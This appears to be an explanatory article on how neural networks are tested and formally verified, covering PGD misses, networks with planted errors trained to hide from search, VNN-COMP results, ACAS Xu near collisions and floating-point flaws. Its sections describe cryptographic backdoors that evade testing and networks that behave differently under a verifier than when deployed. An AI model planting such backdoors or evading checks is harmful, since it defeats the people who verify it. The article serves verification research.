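| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

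At a radius of 0.4, PGD found no error for 976 images that have one within the ball. A tester who relied on PGD would have reported that about 61% of the test images were safe, when only 51% were. PGD was far more likely to fail when the nearest error lay close to the edge of the ball, so that only a small part of the misclassified region was inside.

A longer search might have missed fewer, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) began with much stronger searches in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, and AutoAttack. On six adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, these searches found errors for 13,430 correctly classified test images. A verifier proved most of the others safe, which left 3,200 images with neither an error nor a proof.

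For these images, Zhang and colleagues searched through combinations of ReLUs being on or off instead of moving through the input space. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear, and a standard calculation finds the lowest margin. There are too many combinations to try, so their program fixes a few ReLUs at a time and calculates a lower limit on the margin for all inputs that produce those states. If the limit is above zero, that group of inputs is safe and the program drops it. Otherwise it fixes more ReLUs, starting with the groups that have the lowest limits. It also uses the on-off patterns of images that ordinary searches had almost turned into errors.

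This method found errors for 88 of the 3,200 images. The errors came from ordinary adversarial training, since nobody had planted them, and a million gradient steps per image had missed them. The strong searches missed between 0.65% and 19% of the vulnerable images. The lower figure assumes that the other 3,112 images are all safe, and the higher one that none of them is.

Zhang and colleagues also tried six more attacks on the same images. The most successful was the Square attack, which changes random squares of the image and doesn't use the gradient. It found errors for seven images, while none of the other five found errors for more than two. This suggests that the gradient hindered the search more than it helped for some of these images, though seven is a small sample.

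Exact comparisons like these exist only for networks that a verifier can handle. Most of the networks tested are small, and many were trained in ways that make them easier to verify. Nobody has measured a similar miss rate for a large driving network.

### Trying every brightness

Some changes to an image have so few possible results that a tester can try them all. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, did this with a program called VeriVis. A camera can tilt by any fraction of a degree, but many slightly different angles produce the same image after rounding to whole pixels. For a 224 by 224 image, rotations of up to two degrees either way produce at most 95,496 different results, and making the whole image brighter or darker by up to 100 steps in pixel value produces at most 200.

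VeriVis runs the network on each of these results and doesn't need access to the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could also test commercial services. They tested six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer a car from camera images, and found violations in all fifteen. A violation was a changed label for a classifier, or a change of more than 0.1 in the output of a steering network. For one of the slower classifiers, checking every brightness of one image took about five seconds, and checking every small rotation took about twelve minutes.

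MobileNet, the smallest classifier, had an ordinary accuracy of 70.7%. But it kept its label under all the tested settings of a change for only 28.5% to 34.6% of 100,000 images, depending on which of four changes was applied. The changes included mirroring and mild smoothing, which are not normally considered attacks.

Pei and colleagues also used PGD to search for harmful brightness settings, and reported that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations. This figure counts brightness settings, not images, and is based on averages over ten images per system. A typical network failed at dozens of the 200 settings for a single image. A search that found just one of them would have missed most of the violations but still shown that the network was unsafe for that image. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradient search misses 98% of unsafe images.

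Pei and colleagues found that smoothing an image usually changed its label once the smoothing passed a certain strength, so a tester could find the limit with a few tries. They saw no obvious pattern when they varied brightness instead. In their example, harmful and harmless brightness settings alternated along the scale, so the slope at one setting gives little information about settings further along, and testing only every tenth setting could miss failures in between.

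Combining two changes produced violations that neither produced alone. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Trying all 200 brightness settings with each of the 95,496 rotations would already take 19 million runs per image.

### Pockets made to hide from a search

To test verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks in *SoundnessBench* with errors that guided search cannot find. If a verifier claims that a property holds and no search finds a counterexample, the claim is usually hard to check. For these networks, the researchers already knew that the claim would be false.

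Zhou and colleagues used 26 small networks of nine designs, with between 10 and 75 inputs. Each network had 20 training examples, which were random points with random labels from two classes. Each example had its own perturbation ball, and none of the balls overlapped. In ten of the balls, they chose a point for the network to get wrong. This point was always near a corner of the ball, with every input changed up or down by at least 98% of the allowed amount. With 75 inputs, a ball has about $4 \times 10^{22}$ corners.

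The training had two conflicting goals. One part of the loss pushed the network to misclassify the planted point, but only until the wrong class led by 0.01, because a bigger lead made the point easier for a search to find. The other part was adversarial training, in which PGD repeatedly searched all 20 balls for errors, with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and the network learned to classify whatever PGD found correctly. Adversarial training removes the slopes that would lead a search to the planted point.

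At first, fixing one error tended to bring back an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training on the last 300 inputs that PGD had found for each example, instead of only the newest. When they trained one of the designs on only the newest input, no planted point stayed hidden. Without the limit on the wrong class's lead, at most 1.2 out of 10 planted points stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the limit.

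Afterwards they searched every ball again with AutoAttack and with PGD, this time using 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps, or up to five million gradient calculations per example. The searches found no error in 206 of the 260 balls with a planted counterexample, or in any of the 260 balls without one. The results therefore could not distinguish the 206 balls known to contain an error from the 260 without a planted point.

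The surviving points lie very close to the decision boundary. In one network that Zhou and colleagues measured, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026, in balls of radius 0.5. In another, it was 0.00073, in balls of radius 0.2. The first network has 25 inputs. If its pockets were as thin in every direction as they are in their thinnest direction, each would fill about $10^{-82}$ of its ball. They may be much longer in other directions, as the misclassified regions of image classifiers seem to be.

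Such thin pockets might not matter for a camera. The inputs to these networks range from −1 to 1. If they were pixel values, neighboring values would be about 0.008 apart, roughly ten times the larger of the two distances. Many of the pockets could then fall between the images the camera can store.

These pockets were planted in synthetic tasks, so they do not show how common natural ones are. The data had no pattern to learn, the networks were tiny, and the training rewarded the network for hiding its errors, which ordinary training does not do. The experiment does show that a network can pass a very long search and still have an error in the ball. It also shows that adversarial training can help hide an error, because the training removes errors and the trail that leads to them.

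The benchmark exposed faults in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Each reported balls as proven safe when they contained a planted counterexample. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did this for between a third and all of the planted cases, depending on how they were configured. Both used the same software library, which wrongly treated two settings of an average-pooling layer (which averages neighbouring values) as always equal. Two verifiers may therefore agree without being independent checks. The library's developers have fixed the fault.

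Marabou made false claims about 29 planted cases in three networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside optimisation program, but they have not found the cause. The 2024 version made no false claims on the benchmark, but it could not handle two of those three networks.

### Behaviour that no feasible test can find

Someone who trains a network for a customer can hide errors even better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such a trainer can plant a backdoor in the network. The trainer can then use a secret key to alter any input slightly so that the network gives the wrong output. Without the key, a tester who runs the network on chosen inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which it differs from an honestly trained one.

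The proof assumes that some digital signatures cannot be forged in a feasible amount of time, a standard assumption in cryptography that much of internet security also depends on. Someone who can inspect the network's weights might still notice that something is wrong. Under stronger assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple training methods, even inspecting the weights would not reveal the problem.

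The theorem shows that no feasible test can find every hidden error in every network just by running the network. It still allows for tests that work well on honestly trained networks, because ordinary training doesn't involve a secret key. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about buying a network from someone else and relying on tests to check it.

### Does coverage tell testers when to stop?

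In conventional software, engineers use coverage to decide whether they have tested enough. The simplest measure is the share of lines that at least one test has run. If a braking program has a special rule for wet roads and no test uses it, the coverage report shows the gap. For the most critical aircraft software, certification standards also require tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Gaps in coverage show engineers where to test next, though full coverage does not prove that the program is correct.

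Line coverage is useless for a neural network, because almost any image runs every line of its code. *DeepXplore*, an earlier 2017 paper by the VeriVis team, proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. It combined this measure with a guided search for images on which several networks for the same task disagreed, and found thousands of errors. But Pei and colleagues later acknowledged that such testing tools cannot guarantee that no violations remain.

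Tests can reach full coverage and still miss a pocket, as the hand-built network with one input shows. A single test at 0.9 switches on all three ReLUs, which gives 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. A stricter measure could require a test in every linear region. The network has four, and tests at 0.3, 0.5002, 0.5018 and 0.9 cover them all. The network passes all four tests, but they miss the pocket between 0.5005 and 0.5015. In larger networks, this stricter measure is impractical because 96 ReLUs already have about $8 \times 10^{28}$ combinations of on and off, and nobody knows in advance which of them can occur.

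In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) made higher coverage one of the goals of a guided search. The resulting tests found fewer errors, looked less natural, and produced wrong labels from a narrower range of classes. One likely reason is that a strange pattern can switch on many units without bringing the image closer to the decision boundary.

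Yuan, Pang and Wang, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), kept coverage but measured how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, instead of checking one unit at a time. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2023), found that the diversity of the test images was a better guide than existing coverage measures to how many different faults the tests would reveal. Diversity can help testers choose more images, but it doesn't measure how many faults are left. Adding an image that differs by one pixel step from one already in the test set also barely increases diversity, even if one of the two is in a pocket.

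## Can a proof rule pockets out?

A proof can rule out every pocket, however small, in a stated set of inputs $S$. It must show that the margin is positive everywhere in $S$. For an image classifier, $S$ is usually the perturbation ball around a human-labelled photograph. A verifier works from the network's weights and ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A sound verifier never reports that a false property holds, and a complete one always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. A guided search that reports "safe" whenever it finds no counterexample is unsound.

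### From ranges to linear pieces

The simplest way to cover infinitely many inputs at once is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. In the hand-built network with one input, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so the first ReLU's output is between 0 and 0.5, the second's is between 0 and 0.499, and the third's is between 0 and 0.498. Combining the extremes of these ranges bounds the margin between −1,995 and 1,997.

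That is true but useless, because the margin actually lies between −1 and 1. The calculation treats the three ReLUs as if each could take its worst value independently, although all three depend on the same $x$. It also can't distinguish a safe network from an unsafe one. If we replace the 2,000 in the margin with 500, the margin never falls below 0.5 and there is no pocket, but the ranges still allow a margin of −498.

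Splitting on whether each ReLU is on or off solves the problem. The network has only four linear regions, and in each of them the margin is a linear function of $x$:

| Range of $x$ | ReLUs that are on | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.500 | none | $1$ | 1 |
| 0.500 to 0.501 | first | $1 - 2000(x - 0.500)$ | −1 |
| 0.501 to 0.502 | first and second | $1 - 2000(0.502 - x)$ | −1 |
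| 0.502 to 1 | all three | $1$ | 1 |

A linear function takes its lowest value at one end of its interval, so checking the ends of the four pieces is enough. The check finds the counterexample at 0.501. For the safe version with 500, it finds a lowest margin of 0.5, which proves the property.

If the pocket were a billion times narrower, random testing would need a billion times as many tests to hit it, but a proof would still have only four pieces to check. The work of a proof can grow with the number of input variables, because each one in the larger hand-built network has its own four pieces. With 3,072 input variables there are $4^{3072}$ combinations of pieces, or more than $10^{1849}$, so a verifier has to settle most of them without checking each one.

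### Better bounds, fewer pieces

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best verifiers have largely converged on combining bounds with splitting. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, belongs to a family of methods that began with CROWN.

CROWN-type methods track how each unit depends on the input. If a ReLU stays on or stays off throughout $S$, it is linear there. Otherwise, the verifier replaces it with two straight lines, one never below the ReLU and one never above it. The two ends of the ReLU's input range determine the upper line, but the lower line can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

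In the unsafe hand-built network, the lower line matters only for the second ReLU. A slope of 0 gives a lower limit of −1,995 on the margin, no better than the ranges gave, while a slope of 0.499 gives −999. The tool adjusts the slope automatically with a gradient method, and the α in its name refers to this adjustment.

A lower limit of −999 still proves nothing, so the verifier splits the problem into two branches, for example on the second ReLU. That ReLU is off in the branch where $x$ is at most 0.501 and on in the branch where $x$ is at least 0.501. The new lower limit is exactly −1 in both branches, and running the network at 0.501 confirms the error. For the safe version, the lower limit is 0.5 in both branches, so one split is enough to prove it safe.

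This procedure is called branch and bound, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to search for errors. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many ReLUs can switch within $S$. In a ball of radius 0.01 around 0.3, none of the three ReLUs switches, so the first calculation gives the exact margin.

### A pocket that encodes a puzzle

Branch and bound can still take extremely long, and there is probably no general way to avoid this. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that always did it quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

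The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to satisfy all the clauses at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

$$\mathrm{relu}(c - a - b)$$

is 1 if the clause fails, and 0 otherwise. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, but $x - \mathrm{relu}(2x - 1)$ is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1, so it penalises such values. Add up these terms for all clauses and variables, subtract 0.1, and call the result the margin. It is negative close to each solution of the puzzle and nowhere else. The network has a pocket for every solution, and proving that it has no pocket means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

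NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many large cases are easier. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles. The puzzles had up to 100 variables, and half were solvable. Three verifiers gave the right answer for all 100 networks, while another settled only 59.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear constraints. It first allows values that break the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of on and off. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds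 each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

### Checking every step

There are only finitely many possible stored images, so a verifier could in principle run the network on every image in the ball. Huang and colleagues based their verifier, DLV, on this idea. The user chooses a set of small changes, such as raising or lowering certain values by a fixed step. DLV applies these changes repeatedly, in every combination, and checks the label after each change until the image leaves the region.

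Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the steps being minimal, meaning that the label cannot change and change back between the two ends of a step. Steps of 0.01 are not minimal for the hand-built network, because one of them can jump over the pocket. For stored images, moving one value to the next whole number is a minimal step, because there is no image in between. Huang and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search with minimal steps finds a misclassification if there is one. They concede that such a search is impractical, since even a very small ball contains far too many images.

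Huang and colleagues therefore start with coarse steps and refine them inside the network. The program finds the region of the next layer that corresponds to the original one, and picks finer steps there that together reproduce each coarse step. In one demonstration, they used a network with two inputs that was trained to tell points above a curve from points below it. They chose a square region around the point (3.59, 1.11) and first checked nine points in it, spaced one unit apart. All nine had the same label, although the label changes within the square. Using finer steps in the first hidden layer, the program then found a point with the other label.

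On image classifiers, the program can vary only a small part of the network at a time. It picks the units whose outputs are furthest from the layer's average and treats groups of them as independent. For an ImageNet network, it varied up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million units in the second layer. It found a change that made the network classify one street sign as a "bird house", and it reported another sign as "safe", meaning that it found no error among changes to the selected units. Huang and colleagues also relaxed the rule for refining the steps, because the exact version led to steps too small to compute with. The guarantee for small networks therefore doesn't fully apply to large ones.

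### Taking a vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the weights altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to an image many times, run the network on each noisy copy and output the most common label. If that label wins at least a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and no other label wins more than $p_B$, then the vote has the same winner everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

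$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in the formula for a flat boundary. If we know only that the other labels have a combined share of $1 - p_A$, the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This equals the distance to a flat boundary with an error rate of $1 - p_A$, because a flat boundary is the arrangement in which the vote can change at the shortest distance from the input.

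The vote is correct even inside the hand-built pocket. At $x = 0.501$ with noise of 0.1, only about 0.4% of the noisy copies land in the pocket, so the right label gets 99.6% of the votes. The radius is 0.265, more than 500 times the distance from the centre of the pocket to its edge. But the guarantee applies to the vote, and the original network still has the pocket, so a car that ran that network without the noise would still fail there.

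We have to estimate the share $p_A$ from a sample, because we can't run the network on every possible noisy copy. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that the true share is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. If we run only 100 copies and they all agree, the radius is 1.5σ. The rule of three uses the same calculation with a lower confidence level. Each guarantee has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a million certified images could include a thousand false guarantees.

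Smoothing works on much larger networks than exact verification because it only requires running them. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained a correct label with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. The network was 67% accurate without any radius requirement, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. A distance of 0.5 can change a single colour value by half its range or, if spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, change each by only a third of a pixel step.

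A vehicle would also need a lot of computing power. At 10 frames a second and 100,000 copies per frame, its computer would have to run the network a million times a second.

### Networks trained to be provable

Most ordinary networks are hard to verify, so researchers also train networks to be easier to verify. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) calculated ranges during training like those at the start of this section. They used these ranges to train the network to raise the lower limit on the margin over the whole ball, instead of only the margin at the image or at an error that a search had found.

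This training removes the kind of structure that makes pockets. The hand-built pocket depends on large weights that cancel, which produce very wide ranges. But the training penalises harmless cancellation as well as harmful cancellation. It would penalise even the safe version of the hand-built network, whose computed lower limit is −498 although its real margin never falls below 0.5. This restricts the functions a network can learn, which reduces its accuracy.

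The loss of accuracy grows with the size of the ball. Among the convolutional networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, those trained for larger balls misclassified more of the unaltered digits. Photographs are harder than digits. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs to withstand changes of up to 2 steps in each pixel value. The networks labeled about 80% of the unaltered test images correctly, and about 63% of the test images also had a proof that no such change would alter the correct label. For 8 steps, the figures were about 53% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the unaltered images correctly.

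Part of the loss seems to come from making the network easy to verify rather than from making it robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy under an attack of up to 8 steps was also higher than the provable networks' 35%, but that accuracy was measured by a search and is not proven.

### What verifiers can handle now

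The annual verification competition gives each tool the same problems on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main part of the competition, or 95%. However, 1,080 of those problems came from one set of tiny networks that classify sentences described by 30 numbers. Images were harder, as α,β-CROWN's results show:

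| Task | Weights and constants | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
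| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The time limit was 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problems. These shares don't measure how many ordinary photographs have a proof, because the organisers of these sets had removed problems that a simple method could prove. For the transformers, they had also removed every image for which PGD found an error. The perfect score on VGG16 is less impressive than the network's size suggests, since there were only 18 problems and some allowed changes to just one pixel.

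The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for a vehicle. Postovan and Eraşcu set 45 problems, one for each combination of nine GTSRB images and five ball sizes. The smallest ball allowed each pixel value to change by at most one step. Only two problems were left undecided, so at least seven of the nine images had an error within a single step. The most accurate of the three networks got 96% of the test images right. These networks restrict most of their weights to 1 and −1 to save energy, so other sign classifiers may do better.

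The competition also used networks with planted errors, like those Zhou and colleagues designed to hide from PGD. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50 cases. Its own team proposed that set and three others in the main part of the competition, but the errors it found were real. Branch and bound can therefore find pockets even when there is no slope for a search to follow, at least in small networks.

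Tools with weaker guarantees reported that some properties held when another tool, α,β-CROWN, reported counterexamples. On the CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's results must be false. The likely reason is that NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, a program that samples inputs and then improves the most promising ones, reported that 816 of the 1,080 sentence properties hold, but α,β-CROWN proved only 433 and reported counterexamples to all the others.

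The 2026 competition was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main part, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. The traffic sign, VGG16 and vision transformer problems moved into the main part, where inclusion requires votes from at least half of the participants. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

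The false proofs on the networks with planted errors showed that any verifier's claims are only as reliable as its code. One remedy is to have the verifier write out each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Inputs outside the ball

A proof for a test image covers only the ball of inputs around that image. A photograph that a car takes tomorrow will almost certainly lie outside every ball that engineers have checked.

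Engineers can't solve this by proving the property around every possible image, because no useful classifier has it everywhere. On a straight line from an image of a stop sign to an image of a speed-limit sign, the label has to change somewhere, and two images on either side of that point can be as close together as you like. The change is harmless if the images near it look like neither sign to a person. $S$ would have to contain all realistic images and exclude the meaningless ones, but nobody can write down such a set.

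One remedy is to draw images at random from the conditions of use and try to prove the property around each one. If a verifier succeeds on all of 3,000 such images, engineers can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than one image in 1,000 lacks a proof. This is stronger than passing 3,000 tests, because each proof covers every input in a ball around the image. But on present networks, a verifier would fall far short of 3,000 proofs in a row.

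Another remedy is to verify the ball around each camera image as it arrives. If the image is in a pocket smaller than the ball, the verifier will find two different labels, and the vehicle can treat the image as doubtful. But if the whole ball lies inside a misclassified region, the check passes despite the error. Speed is also a problem, because a camera running at 10 frames a second takes 1,000 frames during one 100-second verification. Only a single calculation of bounds would be fast enough, and that works mainly on networks trained for it.

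When a network has few inputs, a proof can cover every allowed input. One set of problems in the 2025 competition involved control systems whose states are described by two to six numbers, and each problem required a property to hold for every state within stated limits. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in six.

### Changes that pixel distances do not describe

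A ball large enough to include the effects of fog, dusk or a slightly turned camera would also include images that a person would label differently, so the property would be false.

The remedy is to describe the change with a few numbers. If only brightness varies, the possible images lie on a line, and a verifier can split that line into pieces on which the network is linear, as in the hand-built network. Huang and colleagues already defined safety in terms of changes that the user must supply, such as scratches, weather and camera angle.

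Verifiers can now prove that a network's label stays the same under some very small camera movements. For the MetaRoom problems in the 2025 competition, researchers moved a virtual camera through a detailed model of a room and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stayed the same in 94 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in five. The counterexamples may not be real views of the room, because a verifier can combine any pixel values within the recorded limits, including combinations that no camera position produces.

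In another set of problems, a second network generates the images. It takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier analyses this generator together with the network that processes the image, so $S$ has five dimensions instead of thousands. Several tools settled all 21 problems, proving nine and refuting 12. This approach covers changes that no pixel distance could describe, but only for images the generator can produce, so a proof does not cover snow if the generator never learned to produce it.

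### Nobody can define a pedestrian

For a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, engineers can write a rule such as "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, advise a turn". Huang and colleagues describe the lack of such a rule for pixels as the main difficulty with image classification, where the real standard is what a person would see.

Verification of image classifiers therefore relies on the label of one photograph and on the choice of ball around it, and either can be wrong. If the label is wrong, the proof confirms that the network gives that wrong label to every image in the ball. If the ball is too large, it may contain images whose correct label is different, and the network can pass verification only by misclassifying them.

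Even a reasonable property may not cover every error that matters for driving. In a competition problem based on a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the network passes if at least one of its boxes still marks the same object after any allowed change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 cases. The property does not forbid extra boxes, so a network could satisfy it and still report a pedestrian who isn't there, which might make a car brake.

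The best current remedy is to state properties in terms of things that engineers can measure, because a phrase like "looks like a vehicle" has no definition. For example, the verification problems with generated pictures require the predicted distance to a vehicle to stay close to the distance used to draw it. For recognising pedestrians, engineers can require a correct box around every person in a simulated scene, where each person's position is known exactly, but the proof then applies to real pedestrians only to the extent that the simulated ones resemble them.

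### The network in the car rounds its numbers

Most verifiers analyse an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic. The computer in a vehicle rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

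In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of softsign, a function that divides $x$ by $|x| + 1$ and is used in some networks. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that assumed the output never falls as the input rises would be wrong for the real program.

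Jia and Rinard (2020) used such differences in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* to find misclassified images inside balls that a complete verifier had declared safe. They adjusted the brightness of a test image until the verifier could only just prove that the ball around it contained no errors. Then they searched near the edge of that ball for an image that the network misclassified because of rounding. These errors lie extremely close to the decision boundary, so they matter most when someone is deliberately looking for them.

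A network built to deceive a verifier can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large difference in its output. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity constructed networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and behave differently in the vehicle than in the verifier. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Some verifiers allow for rounding, but Szász and colleagues show that correct limits on the exact output may not hold for the rounded output of the deployed program.

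Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025, the competition's organisers found some counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They changed the rules for 2026, so a counterexample now proves a rival tool wrong only if it violates the property exactly, on a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases repeatable but does not settle which answer is right.

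Verifying the deployed code directly would be the most thorough remedy, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights and constants. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the pieces and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

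A more practical remedy is to prove a larger margin than the property needs. If an analysis of the vehicle's hardware and software shows that rounding changes the margin by at most 0.001, engineers can require a proven margin above 0.001 instead of above zero, though some borderline images will fail this stricter requirement. Engineers can also convert the network to whole-number arithmetic and verify that version, because sums of whole numbers are the same in any order as long as they stay within the range the computer can store.

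## Do these failures appear in real driving and flying systems?

A network's error endangers people only if the vehicle acts on it for long enough. To find out whether it does, engineers have to examine the closed loop, in which each output moves the vehicle and so changes the next input. Researchers have done this in detail for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, because its networks read five numbers instead of an image.

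### Correct advice, followed by a collision

The original version of ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It rates five options: no turn, a weak turn to either side (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to either side (3 degrees per second). The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

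In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks of ten properties, some on a single network and some on dozens. They proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. For example, they proved that 42 networks always order a turn in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft straight ahead.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the property that "no turn" should never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. The remaining counterexample was a real error. When the aircraft were well separated in height and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should have advised either continuing that turn or ending it, but for one input it advised neither. The same discrepancy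 had already appeared in simulations.

All of these properties concern a single output. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead asked whether an aircraft that follows the advice can still have a near collision, which means coming within 500 feet of the other aircraft horizontally with no vertical separation left. They made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft starts every turn immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. Their program works backwards from the near collisions:

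1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups by position, speed and heading. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the two aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only those from which the advice leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing is left, which proves the group safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.
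5. In the second case, replay the encounter from that starting point without rounding, to check that the near collision is real.

The program usually found a real near collision in less than a minute. In one, the network turned its aircraft as soon as the other came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A network can satisfy a property such as "always turn when an aircraft is straight ahead" and still fail like this. In another, a faster aircraft approached from behind, and the slower one was already moving out of the way when the system turned it back into the faster one's path.

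A third encounter lasted 159 seconds and went wrong near the end, when the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" as the other aircraft passed directly behind. There, the angle describing its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network's input jumped across its whole range although the true direction had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near collision. A limit on the network's slope would not have prevented it, because the two inputs were far apart.

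They proved the system safe for aircraft flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 mph), but only for a version that rounds its inputs. The proof also checks for near collisions only once per second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Just below the proven range, at 964 feet per second, the program found a near collision in the original system.

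### What 300 million simulations missed

An earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with the aircraft closing in height, drawing starting situations evenly from the whole operating range. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 near collisions each, or one in 88,000 encounters. The batches with the aircraft closing in height averaged 0.07 each, so a single batch would have contained no near collisions about 93% of the time.

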